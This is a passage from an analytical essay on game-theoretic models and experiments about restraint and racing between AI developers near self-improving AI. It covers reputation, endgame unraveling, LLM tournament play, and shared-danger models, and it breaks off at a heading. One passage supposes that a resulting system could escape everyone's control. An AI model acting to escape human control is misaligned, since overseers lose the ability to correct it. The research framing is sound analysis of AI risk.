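Cooperation can last even if nobody is fooled. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which the developer knows that its rival is selfish, but the rival isn't sure that the developer knows. The rival imitates tit for tat, hoping to deceive the developer, and the developer pretends to be deceived because it also gains from cooperating. Cooperation until near the end remains rational as long as the rival's selfishness isn't common knowledge. AI executives could therefore privately doubt each other's promises and still act as if they believed them. A public admission could do more harm than years of private doubt, because it would end the pretense.

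The kind of suspicion also matters. A developer might suspect that its rival prefers mutual restraint to winning alone, perhaps because the rival fears what it would build itself. Kreps and colleagues find that this suspicion can sustain cooperation only if both sides have it. If everyone knows that the developer is selfish, everyone knows that it will defect in the last round. A rival that likes mutual restraint then gains nothing by restraining itself alone, so restraint unravels as before. Even when both sides have the suspicion, they cooperate only if each expects the other to.

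Benoît and Krishna prove that the same small chance of irrationality can support almost any pattern of play in a long game, including patterns that favor one player. The irrational players in their proof don't care about any outcome, and the irrationality appears only near the end of the game. It makes both a good ending and a bad one possible, and players can use these to reward or punish earlier moves. So even an observer who knew exactly what each developer suspected about the other couldn't tell from that alone how the two would behave.

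Doubt about a rival's patience can also undermine restraint that would otherwise hold. In *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2010), each player knows its own patience but not the other's. Suppose patient developers use the grim trigger and impatient ones always defect. With the usual payoffs, a developer with a discount factor of 0.9 will try restraint if it sees at least a 6 percent chance that its rival will too. A developer with a discount factor of 0.6 is also patient enough for restraint, but it needs at least a 50 percent chance. Each developer must therefore judge whether its rival is patient and whether that rival is confident enough of restraint in return. The paper shows that these conditions continue through infinitely many levels of beliefs about beliefs.

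### A reputation that its owner may soon not need

Kreps and colleagues' model suggests that AI developers can learn little from each other's good behavior. As long as a selfish rival is sure to imitate a committed one, the two behave identically, so a developer's estimate of which it faces doesn't change. Five years of restraint would show only that restraint had been worthwhile for the rival during that time. Similarly, Anthropic's statement that it expects to slow down if others verifiably do could come from a committed reciprocator or from a selfish company hoping to pass for one. Behavior becomes informative only when a selfish company would lose more by holding back than its reputation is worth.

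The prize gives a selfish rival a reason to defect earlier. In the five-round game, a rival that defects in round 1 gains 2 points and loses 8 in later rounds. Suppose defecting might also make it independent, so that it would collect those 8 points whatever the developer did. It then loses them only if the attempt fails, so it will defect in round 1 if its chance of success is above 75 percent. The threshold falls to 67 percent in round 2 and 50 percent in round 3, because a good reputation is worth less when fewer rounds remain. If success brought more than independence, the rival would defect at even lower chances of success.

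A reputation for restraint is therefore more useful to a company that expects to need its rivals' cooperation for a long time than to one that expects to win soon. If a rival's leaders become convinced that they are about to automate AI research, their past restraint is a less reliable guide to what they will do next, even if they have never broken a promise.

Changes of leadership add another difficulty, because the commitment may belong to a person rather than to the company or state. An unexpected change works much like a random end. If there is a 20 percent chance each round that a leader will leave and the trust will end, a discount factor of 0.9 falls to 0.72, which is still high enough for the grim trigger to sustain cooperation. A public departure date is more dangerous because it can act as a known last round. An American president's last day in office, for instance, is public years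 ahead. If Salmi's model applies, cooperation can continue almost until the leader leaves when only the leader knows the date. A partner who hears a convincing rumor about the date may do best to ignore it.

A sale or a new chief executive can also damage restraint, even if the newcomer intends to keep every promise. Rivals know that a selfish buyer could take over a company with a reputation for restraint, maintain that reputation while it was useful, and defect when the step came within reach. In the five-round game, suppose the rival replaces its leader just before round 3, and the developer lowers its estimate of the chance that the rival is committed from 50 percent to 40 percent. Restraint is now worth 6.8 points to the developer and defection is worth 7, so the developer defects.

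## How people and AI models behave as the end approaches

In theory, rivals who know when their game will end may defect from the start or cooperate almost to the last round, depending on what they believe about each other. In experiments since the 1950s that paid people to play such games, most players cooperated for a while and then stopped as the known last round approached, a drop called the end effect. No experiment has offered a prize comparable to self-improving AI, but the results show how strongly people react to an approaching end and how much of that reaction they learn only through practice.

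### Known and random endings

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. In half of the sessions, the students knew that a game would last exactly one, two or four rounds. In the other half, some games had a three-in-four chance of continuing after each round, decided by rolling a four-sided die. Such games last four rounds on average, so students in both kinds of session could expect equally long games, but only those in fixed-length games knew which round would be the last.

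| Round | Cooperation when the game lasts exactly four rounds | Cooperation when the game lasts four rounds on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 46% |
| 2 | 22% | 41% |
| 3 | 19% | 39% |
| 4 | 11% | 35% |

When students knew a game would last four rounds, they cooperated in the last round about as rarely as students who met a partner only once, 9 to 10 percent of whom cooperated. A known ending also reduced cooperation in the first round, compared with games that had no known ending but the same expected number of future rounds.

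Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs. By the grim-trigger formula, lasting restraint requires a discount factor of at least 0.54 with one set and 0.45 with the other. When the chance of another round was one half, lasting restraint was an equilibrium only with the second set. Both students cooperated in 19 percent of rounds with those payoffs and 3 percent with the others, so they responded to the prospect of future rounds roughly as the theory predicts. But cooperation was low even when lasting restraint was an equilibrium. With a three-in-four chance of another round, which is above both thresholds, both students cooperated in only about a quarter of rounds.

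Normann and Wallace (2011), in *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation*, compared games with a known end, an unknown end and two kinds of random end, and found no significant difference in average cooperation. They suggest that people may need practice, such as replaying the whole game, before backward induction affects them much. Dal Bó's results fit this explanation. In the first game students played under each rule, cooperation averaged 32 percent when the game was known to last four rounds and 40 percent in the equally long game with a random end. By the tenth game, the figures were 21 and 46 percent.

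In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) gave people much more practice, between 23 and 77 games each. When the chance of another round was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium, cooperation fell with experience and settled at a low level.

People take time to adjust when their interactions become less likely to continue. Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand (2018), in *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, moved players from games that were likely to continue to games that were likely to stop. Cooperation stayed higher than usual for the first few of the shorter games, then faded. A habit of restraint between AI developers might similarly last slightly longer than the reason for it. That delay would help developers more than it helped the players, because developers may face the decisive step only once.

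### How practice changes the end effect

For years, experiments seemed to disagree about whether practice makes cooperation unravel. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) contrasts two well-known studies. In 1986, Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker found that as people gained experience, both players defected from an earlier round onward, as if they were learning backward induction. But in Andreoni and Miller's ten-round games, the first defection came later with practice, on average in round 1.5 of the first game and round 5.5 of the last.

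Embrey and colleagues explained the contradiction by reanalyzing the raw data of five earlier experiments with 340 participants and running a new one. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperation and defection. With practice, most people settle on a threshold strategy, in which they cooperate until a chosen round or until their partner defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. This removes many pointless early defections, so cooperation rises in the first rounds. Meanwhile, a player who expects the partner to defect in round seven learns to defect in round six, so cooperation collapses earlier. Whether average cooperation rises or falls depends on which kind of learning is faster.

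In the new experiment, students at New York University played 20 or 30 games against changing partners. The games had either four or eight rounds, and the payoffs made cooperation either easy or hard. Both sets of payoffs gave each player 51 points for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. With the easy payoffs, a lone defector got 63 and the other player got 22. With the hard ones, the defector got 87 and the other player got 5.

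Embrey and colleagues also calculated how confident a player must be that their partner is using the grim trigger for it to be at least as good a choice as always defecting. The table shows this threshold alongside cooperation in the first 15 games and in later games.

| Game | Confidence needed | First-round cooperation, early → late games | Last-round cooperation, early → late games |
|---|---|---|---|
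| Hard, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% → 20% | 4% → 3% |
| Hard, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% → 57% | 8% → 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% → 45% | 10% → 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% → 88% | 9% → 3% |

The rows that need 41 percent confidence are the most informative. If people cooperated because they could not reason back from the last round, they should have cooperated more in the first round of the eight-round game than in that of the four-round game, because the reasoning takes twice as many steps. The difference in first-round cooperation was not statistically significant. A longer game seems to increase cooperation mainly because the players have more to gain from it.

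This is bad news for restraint when the prize is large. In an eight-round game with the payoffs used earlier for AI developers and no discounting, restraint throughout earns 24 points against a rival using the grim trigger, while defecting at once earns 12. A developer therefore needs to be only about 8 percent confident that its rival is using the grim trigger for restraint to be worthwhile. If defecting against a restrained rival also won a prize of 10 points, the developer would need to be 33 percent confident. With a prize of more than 12 points, no amount of confidence would be enough. If developers weigh these gains the way the students seem to have done, a distant end date will not protect restraint for long once the prize is within reach.

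Unraveling was slow in the easy eight-round game. Among pairs whose cooperation survived the first round, the most common round in which cooperation broke down moved about one round earlier every ten games. Embrey and colleagues then fitted a learning model to each student and simulated 1,000 games. First-round cooperation stayed high for a long time, but by the thousandth game only 20 percent of the simulated players cooperated in round four and 1 percent in round eight. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent.

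Reaction speed also matters, as Axelrod argued. Embrey and colleagues cite Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea's 2012 conclusion that cooperation unravels less when players can react quickly.

### The first time through

AI developers will not be able to repeat the approach to self-improving AI thirty times, so the closest comparison in these experiments may be each person's first game, before anyone had learned when to defect. In the eight- and ten-round experiments that Embrey and colleagues reanalyzed, 36 to 61 percent of players cooperated in the first round of their first game, and 14 to 37 percent cooperated in its last round. In their final game, 63 to 93 percent cooperated in the first round and 0 to 27 percent in the last.

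Beginners therefore cooperated less than experienced players at the start and, in most of these experiments, more at the end. Their cooperation often failed early, for no good strategic reason, and sometimes lasted when defecting would have benefited them. It did not unravel neatly from the last round backward. If AI developers behave like beginners, a known last round would be less certain to end their restraint, but that restraint could also break down well before anyone had reason to expect it.

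Companies and governments are not quite beginners, however. They have advisers who know the theory, they can rehearse, and they have dealt with each other many times before, though never when self-improving AI was close.

### People who refuse to defect first

Thirty games may be too few to show how practice changes behavior. So for *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had the same people play online on 20 weekdays in August 2015. Of the 113 who started, 94 finished, playing an average of 375 ten-round games each against anonymous partners who changed after every game. In each round, players earned 5 points each if both cooperated and 3 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator earned 1.

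Over the first week, the first defection came earlier and earlier, as in the shorter experiments. After the seventh day, Mao and colleagues found no further change from day to day. More than 84 percent of choices over the month were cooperative.

The explanation seems to be that 36 of the 94 players would not defect first. Even after partners had betrayed them in the final rounds for three weeks, they kept cooperating until the other player stopped. From the second day on, they earned less than everybody else. In a survey afterward, 33 of them described cooperating this way as a deliberate policy. Some mentioned fairness or the other player's welfare, while others thought it was in their own long-run interest.

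The other players had learned that a random partner might well be one of these people, so it made sense for them to cooperate until near the end. When Mao and colleagues simulated a population without such cooperators, cooperation unraveled all the way to the first round within 400 games. When they made up 40 percent of the population, cooperation was still stable after 4,000 games. In the simulations, preventing complete unraveling required them to be at least about 10 percent of the population.

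This is the most encouraging result for restraint, and it supports Kreps and colleagues' idea that a few committed reciprocators can keep selfish players cooperating. But it doesn't apply well to AI developers. In the experiment, 36 dependable people could support cooperation among 94 because partners changed constantly and nobody knew whom they would meet next. A developer faces the same few rivals every time, and we can't infer from a 40 percent share of cooperators among the public whether a particular company or government is one.

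Players also risked little by being dependable. A player whose partner defected in round nine, and who then defected in round ten, still earned 44 points, 12 percent fewer than the 50 from a fully cooperative game. A new game then began within minutes. A developer that held back while its rival won a permanent advantage could lose far more, and would have no next game in which to recover.

The high average also hides the end of the game, which matters most here. The selfish majority still defected in the last two or three rounds, even when they had plenty of dependable partners. Defecting that late does little harm when all ten rounds count equally. But if the last round decides who gets the prize, years of earlier cooperation may not change the outcome.

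### Games that a player can end

The prisoner's dilemmas in these experiments ended regardless of what the players did, but in the centipede game a player can end play by taking the money.

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested it in 1992. In their experiment and the many that followed, people rarely took the money at the first chance, even though backward induction implies that they should. They usually passed for several moves, but both players rarely kept passing to the end. McKelvey and Palfrey could explain their results with a model in which only about 5 percent of players were altruists and the others sometimes passed because their opponent might be an altruist.

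It is unclear whether skill at backward reasoning makes people stop the game sooner. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij (2009) tested chess players and found that every grandmaster stopped at the first opportunity. When Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff tried to repeat the result, none of their sixteen grandmasters stopped there.

Money has a clearer effect. In a 2002 experiment with a three-player centipede game, James Parco, Amnon Rapoport and William Stein found that larger incentives made people more likely to learn to stop early. Most of the evidence for late unraveling comes from experiments with tiny stakes. In Dal Bó's experiment, for instance, a student gained 12.5 or 17.5 cents by defecting against a cooperative partner. If people defect sooner when more money is involved, those experiments probably overstate how long restraint would last between developers competing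 for an enormous prize.

### A race for a prize

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online to play companies racing in pairs to develop a technology. In each round, each company chose Safe development, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. The company ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and the two companies split the money if they tied.

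If a company that had made Unsafe choices won or tied, it might suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The data did not support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90 percent as with 60 percent. Their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task before the race, did not predict their choices either.

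The payoffs suggest one reason the maximum risk mattered so little. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds. Two companies that always choose Safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once and its rival doesn't respond, it finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, its chance of a setback is only 10 percent, and it can expect about 99 units. Because such a small lead wins everything, a little cheating is very tempting, even to a company that would never race recklessly from start to finish.

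The strongest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was imitation. If the two companies were level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of switching to Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these associations were found after the fact and do not show that one choice caused the next.

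In some ways, the experiment makes racing more attractive than the endgame argument does. Two companies that both chose Unsafe earned 2 units each in that round, while two that both chose Safe earned only 1, so only the risk of a setback made mutual restraint attractive. But the experiment leaves out what makes the AI prize a threat to restraint. Choosing Unsafe could not end the race sooner, the trailing company could still catch up until chance ended the game, and neither player had to live in a world the other controlled afterward.

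Role-playing games come closer to that situation, though with much looser evidence. In the tabletop exercise *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and technology companies competing to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarizes what the exercise's three senior facilitators observed in 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Cooperation was hard to achieve, and governments usually had to impose it. Even when teams had agreed to slow down and work on safety, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Races often split the players into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

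The losing players thus acted before retaliation became useless, as Powell's account of wars before a shift in power would predict. The facilitators also noticed that several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, so no single player pulled ahead of the others. But these are recollections, with no comparison group or count of how often each thing happened. The designers created the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, which may have led players to expect a dangerous race and act it out.

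### Language models

Companies and governments may increasingly ask AI systems for strategic advice or let them negotiate. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, entered language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in seven tournaments against classic strategies such as tit for tat and the grim trigger. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the earlier examples about AI developers. Before each move, the models received the rules, the history of the match and the chance that it would end after that round, and they had to explain each choice in writing.

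Grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 50 percent, so a calculating player should be willing to cooperate with a reciprocating partner when the chance of ending is 10 or 25 percent, but not when it is 75 percent. Google's and OpenAI's models reacted very differently.

| Chance of ending after each round | Cooperation by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |
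|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini stopped cooperating where the theory predicts it would. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever, and it was eliminated from the tournament with the shortest games because more successful strategies replaced low-scoring ones. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku played only in a tournament where each round had a 10 percent chance of being the last, and it was the most forgiving of the three models there. After a partner exploited it, it cooperated in the next round 63 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for OpenAI's model and 9 percent for Google's.

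Payne and Alloui-Cros had a Gemini Flash model and Claude 3 Haiku, which was also one of the players, classify a tenth of the almost 32,000 explanations the models wrote. Gemini's explanations mentioned the length of the game about 95 percent of the time and OpenAI's about 76 percent. When the chance of ending was 25 percent, Gemini cooperated in 63 percent of the cases where its explanation mentioned the length of the game and in 82 percent of those where it didn't. OpenAI's models cooperated slightly more when their explanations mentioned it. In one case, GPT-4o mini's explanation mentioned the 75 percent chance of ending, but the model cooperated anyway to build trust.

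Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models reason about the future instead of repeating what they have read. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. A model's written explanation may not reflect what produced its choice, and any game theory textbook includes the advice to defect when a game is nearly over. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, with small models that were several generations old by the end of 2026. In the tournament where OpenAI's model cooperated most, it made just 194 choices before it disappeared.

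None of the models knew which round would be the last, so the tournaments tested how they respond when future rounds become less likely, not whether they reason backward from a known end. Still, the difference between Gemini and GPT-4o mini matters for rivals who rely on such systems, because two developers could receive the same estimate that the step was near, ask different models what to do, and get opposite advice. A developer that knew its rival was using a model like Gemini would have good reason to expect defection once the estimate became alarming enough.

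## When the last step endangers everyone

No player in these experiments could ruin both sides by defecting at the end, but a careless step toward self-improving AI might, for example if the resulting system escaped everyone's control. A developer that fears what it would build may therefore prefer to hold back, at least as long as its rival does too. In that case, the fifth premise of the endgame argument, that defecting is best at the last step whatever the rival does, would be false.

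### A last round that can end well or badly

The proof that restraint unravels assumes that the last round has only one equilibrium, but shared danger can create a second one. Consider a game with two equally weighted rounds. The first round is a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. In the second, the developers choose whether to take the last step to self-improving AI, which may ruin them both.

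| Round two | Rival holds back | Rival takes the step |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 3 for each | −1 for the developer, 2 for the rival |
| **Developer takes the step** | 2 for the developer, −1 for the rival | 0 for each |

If the rival holds back, the developer gets 3 points by holding back and 2 by taking the step. If the rival takes the step, the developer loses 1 point by holding back and gets 0 by taking it too. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to hold back and also for both to take the step, but each gets 3 points more if both hold back. So the developers can plan to hold back in round two if both showed restraint in round one, and to take the step otherwise. Under this plan, a developer that defects in round one gains 2 points in that round but loses 3 in round two, so neither defects, even though both know which round is last.

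*Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) proves a general version of this for players who repeat one stage game many times. The theorem requires that each player prefer one of the stage game's equilibria to another, so that the worse one can serve as a punishment near the end. Under weak further conditions, a long enough game can sustain almost any average payoffs that the folk theorem allows in an endless one. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) restates the theorem, whose conditions include those that suffice for the folk theorem in endless games. A known last round therefore does little harm to cooperation in a long game if the stage game has a better and a worse equilibrium for each player.

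However, the developers might not carry out the punishment. After a defection in round one, the plan has both of them take a step that leaves each with 0, although each would get 3 if they forgave the defection. If they expect to forgive, the threat won't deter anyone. *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1993) examines which equilibria survive this problem. The more dangerous the step, the stronger the case for forgiving. But forgiveness doesn't weaken restraint at that step, because holding back together is an equilibrium there whatever happened earlier.

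### How much danger it takes

In the earlier worked example, the prize was worth 100 points, and a developer defected once its chance of winning exceeded about 0.20. Now let the step have a 40 percent chance of destroying whoever wins, and count destruction as 0. The prize is then worth 60 on average, and defection is worth

5 + 0.9 × [60q + 10(1 − q)] = 14 + 45q.

Defecting is worth no more than the 30 points from lasting restraint as long as q, the chance of winning, is at most 16/45, or about 0.36. In the unraveling example, restraint had to fail when this chance reached 0.25. Defecting in that round is now worth only 25.25 points, so restraint can hold there and in the rounds before it. If the chance later rises above 0.36, the same unraveling starts from that later round.

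Scoring destruction as 0 makes it only 10 points worse than an open race. A developer that considers destruction worse than that would hold back at a lower risk of it. The table shows how likely destruction must be before a developer would turn down even a certain win.

| Value of destruction to the developer | Chance of destruction at which it refuses a certain win |
|---|---|
| 0 | 72% |
| −100 | 36% |
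| −1,000 | 7% |

These figures assume the developer can avoid the danger by holding back, but it can't if its rival will take the step anyway. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) shows how much this matters, using a game in which two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives that player a benefit of 1 and exposes both to an expected damage of r. Conitzer works through damages of 1/4, 3/4 and 3/2, first assuming that two attempts are twice as dangerous as one, then that they are no more dangerous than one.

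| Expected damage r | Two attempts are twice as dangerous | Two attempts are no more dangerous than one |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both start, and both gain |
| Above 1 | Neither starts, whatever the other does | Trust dilemma |

The right-hand column fits a world in which self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which, so a second attempt adds no danger. Conitzer suspects the truth lies between the two columns. The fifth premise is true in the first two rows and false in the third, where either nobody wants to start or each player wants to start only if the other does.

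Conitzer illustrates the trust dilemma with two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if the house is flammable, one tenant's candles will burn all of it down. Each would go without candles if the other did. But a tenant whose neighbor lights candles anyway is no safer going without, so both may light them. Conitzer thinks people would end up in this situation only through habit, perhaps because they had always used tiny candles and the shops now sell only big ones. Similarly, AI developers have always pushed ahead with weaker systems, so they may expect each other to push ahead with self-improving ones. Conitzer's game leaves out a further reason to do so. In a race for a lasting advantage, a developer that starts too might stop its rival from winning.

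Commercial competition can also keep developers in the prisoner's dilemma even when the danger is large. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies that each gain from arriving earlier but bear only part of the danger their speed creates. With Gan's illustrative numbers, three racing companies get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, while a common rule on research would stretch that period to 69 months. One company's restraint doesn't slow the race, because the others still gain as much as before from speeding up.

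### Holding back if the other side does

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for the United States racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. It assumes that the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, but a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished. To outclass every army and every other AI system, the technology would also have to improve extremely fast, which would leave the least time to learn how to control it. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over their own country, making a coup more likely.

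If they are right, a state doesn't need to be sure that its rival will hold back. Their illustration uses payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0, which fit their argument if read as the payoffs for mutual restraint, racing alone, a mutual race and being left behind. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p gets 10p on average by holding back and 2p + (1 − p) by racing, so holding back is better when p is above 1/9. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

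Another of their examples shows how quickly that number can rise. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It considers China building superintelligence just as bad as losing control, and sees a 20 percent chance of that if it holds back, so it builds. Even though it recognizes the danger, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too, because being beaten is a total loss and building carries only a 10 percent risk of one.

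*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calculates how bad a catastrophe must be for restraint to become rational. A state can race, with an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, with none. The paper bases the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. It sets the value of a safe win at 1 and measures the harm from a catastrophe against that. For two evenly matched states, its formulas give these thresholds:

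| Winner's advantage (from 0 to 1) | Technological uncertainty | Both race if the harm is below | Both pause if the harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, both outcomes are equilibria and the states face a trust dilemma. More uncertainty about the technology favors a pause, because cutting corners then improves a state's chance of winning by less. Even in the first row, a government that considers human extinction more than nine times as bad as victory is good should pause whatever its rival does.

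Unequal rivals can end up in a fourth situation, which the paper calls Subversion. Suppose the leader would win 90 percent of the time if both paused, and the assumptions of the first row still hold. Once the harm exceeds about 1, the leader will pause whatever the trailing state does, but the trailing state will race against a paused leader until the harm reaches about 3.7. Between those two values, the leader pauses while the trailing state races, which gives the trailing state its best chance to overtake.

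The paper lists its single round as a limitation, but a single round is the right choice for testing the fifth premise because that premise concerns only the last step.

### Backward induction toward stopping

Restraint can also survive a longer race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same steady speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never resume. Each firm earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends only on how advanced the leader is, and it never falls as the leader advances. Once both firms have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

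At first, the gain from going further outweighs the risk. Eventually the firms reach a point where each would rather stop if the other does too. Fudenberg and Koh prove, by working backward, that firms never pass that point if they see each other's decisions immediately and know each other to be rational.

1. If one firm has already stopped, the other has only its own extra profit to weigh against the extra risk. At this point the risk is larger, so it stops.
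2. If both firms are still going, either can stop in the knowledge that the other will see it and, by the first step, stop at once. Stopping therefore ends the danger for both. Going on would bring a firm less than that even if its rival stood still, so neither goes on.

Each firm expects that if it stops, the other will too, whereas each player in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma expects the other to defect in the last round regardless.

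In one of their examples, each firm earns a share of a prize that grows with its technology. The firms stop no later than the technology level

(1/κ) × ln[(β + γ/2) / λ₀],

where λ₀ is the risk at the start, κ is how fast the risk grows, β is how fast the prize grows, and γ is how strongly a lead increases a firm's share. Set β = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2. If the firms split the prize evenly whoever leads, γ is 0 and the limit is about 1.0. If γ is 1, so that a lead of one unit brings a 73 percent share, the limit rises to about 3.5.

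Backward induction stops the race at the limit, but the race can still be extremely dangerous. With these numbers, the chance of disaster before the limit is 22 percent without rivalry over shares and 78 percent with it.

The result also depends on firms stopping permanently. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms could resume, their threats to resume could make the race continue past the limit or end much earlier. AI developers are in this less predictable situation, since a company that pauses a training program can restart it.

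Another assumption is that the danger ends when the race does. If the dangerous systems keep running, a firm that already faces a high risk has less future profit to protect, and so less reason to avoid a little more risk. Whether firms stop then depends on how fast the risk is growing, not how high it is. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 10 percent, the limit stays at about 1.0 without rivalry over shares, but disappears when γ is 1.

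### Late news and a rival that may never stop

The proof assumes that each firm sees the other stop. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that learn of a stop only after a random delay. If one unit of time in their example is a year, a continuing race has a 63 percent chance of causing a disaster within a year. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. If the news arrives faster, both firms always stop eventually, although each would prefer to stop second and may wait a while for the other. Delay alone does little harm when the danger is this great and both firms are certain to be rational.

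Doubt about the rival has a much larger effect. Suppose each firm might be a type that never stops, and news takes two years to arrive on average. The outcome then depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational.

| Chance that the rival is rational | Outcome for two rational firms |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | They always race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | They may stop together at once or race forever |
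| Above 17% | Stopping first can pay, so endless racing becomes less likely as trust grows |

These thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in the example. If the danger were smaller, each firm would need more trust before it would stop. With a 45 percent chance of disaster within a year instead of 63 percent, the same formulas give a threshold of about 38 percent confidence for either firm.

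Faster news can make restraint harder at first and easier only when it becomes faster still. For example, if two firms each see only an 8 percent chance that the other is rational, they may still stop together when news takes more than about 2.3 years on average. If it takes between 7 months and 2.3 years, they always race until disaster. Stopping first starts to be worthwhile only when news takes less than 7 months.

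The reason is that the firms have two ways to stop. They can stop together on an agreed date, but then each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other stopped. Slow news discourages waiting, but faster news makes waiting attractive enough to ruin the agreement. Or one firm can stop first and rely on the other to follow, which is safe only if the other finds out soon. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore ruin an agreement to stop together without making it safe to stop first. And if the firms see less than about a 5 percent chance that the other is rational, even instant news won't help.

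### Slowing down instead of stopping

Pacing is less drastic than a permanent stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can change speed at any moment, and disaster is possible only when AI capabilities are ahead of safety. Firms race when the hazard is low and pace when it is high, and in a middle range both are equilibria.

Two amounts of lost profit growth set the limits of that range. Let α be how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β how fast it shrinks with its rival's, and g the speed of safety research as a share of full development speed. Two firms that pace together each give up growth of (1 − g)(α − β), and pacing becomes possible once the hazard reaches that level. A firm that paces alone gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival's continued progress also reduces its profit. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard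 exceeds this larger amount.

In one of their cases, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, and the firms discount the future heavily. When two firms are level, permanent pacing is worth 0.40 times current profit to each, and racing is worth 0.345. If one firm is slightly ahead and slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout, the leader gets 0.340. The leader therefore does slightly better by racing, even though both firms would prefer to pace.

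Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g were 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that kept pace with safety would give up little growth.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder, but how much secrecy pacing can withstand depends on the hazard. The table uses the same numbers and assumes a constant hazard whenever capabilities are ahead of safety.

| Hazard | Equilibria when progress is visible | Longest hidden period that pacing survives |
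|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing only | None |
| 0.6 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 units of time |
| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 units of time |
| 1.2 | Pacing only | Any length |

The unit of time is arbitrary. A firm that fears the disaster only slightly more than it wants the growth will abandon pacing if its rival can hide even a little progress, but a firm that is frightened enough will keep pacing however much progress its rival might be hiding.

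Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's models includes a prize that leaves the loser unable to catch up. A lead brings more profit, but the other firm can keep developing until it chooses to stop. The models therefore show that shared danger can restrain rivals when leads are valuable, but not how much danger it would take to outweigh permanent dominance. In the worked example, that amount depended heavily on how bad the developer considered its own destruction.

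### Rivals who do not share the fear

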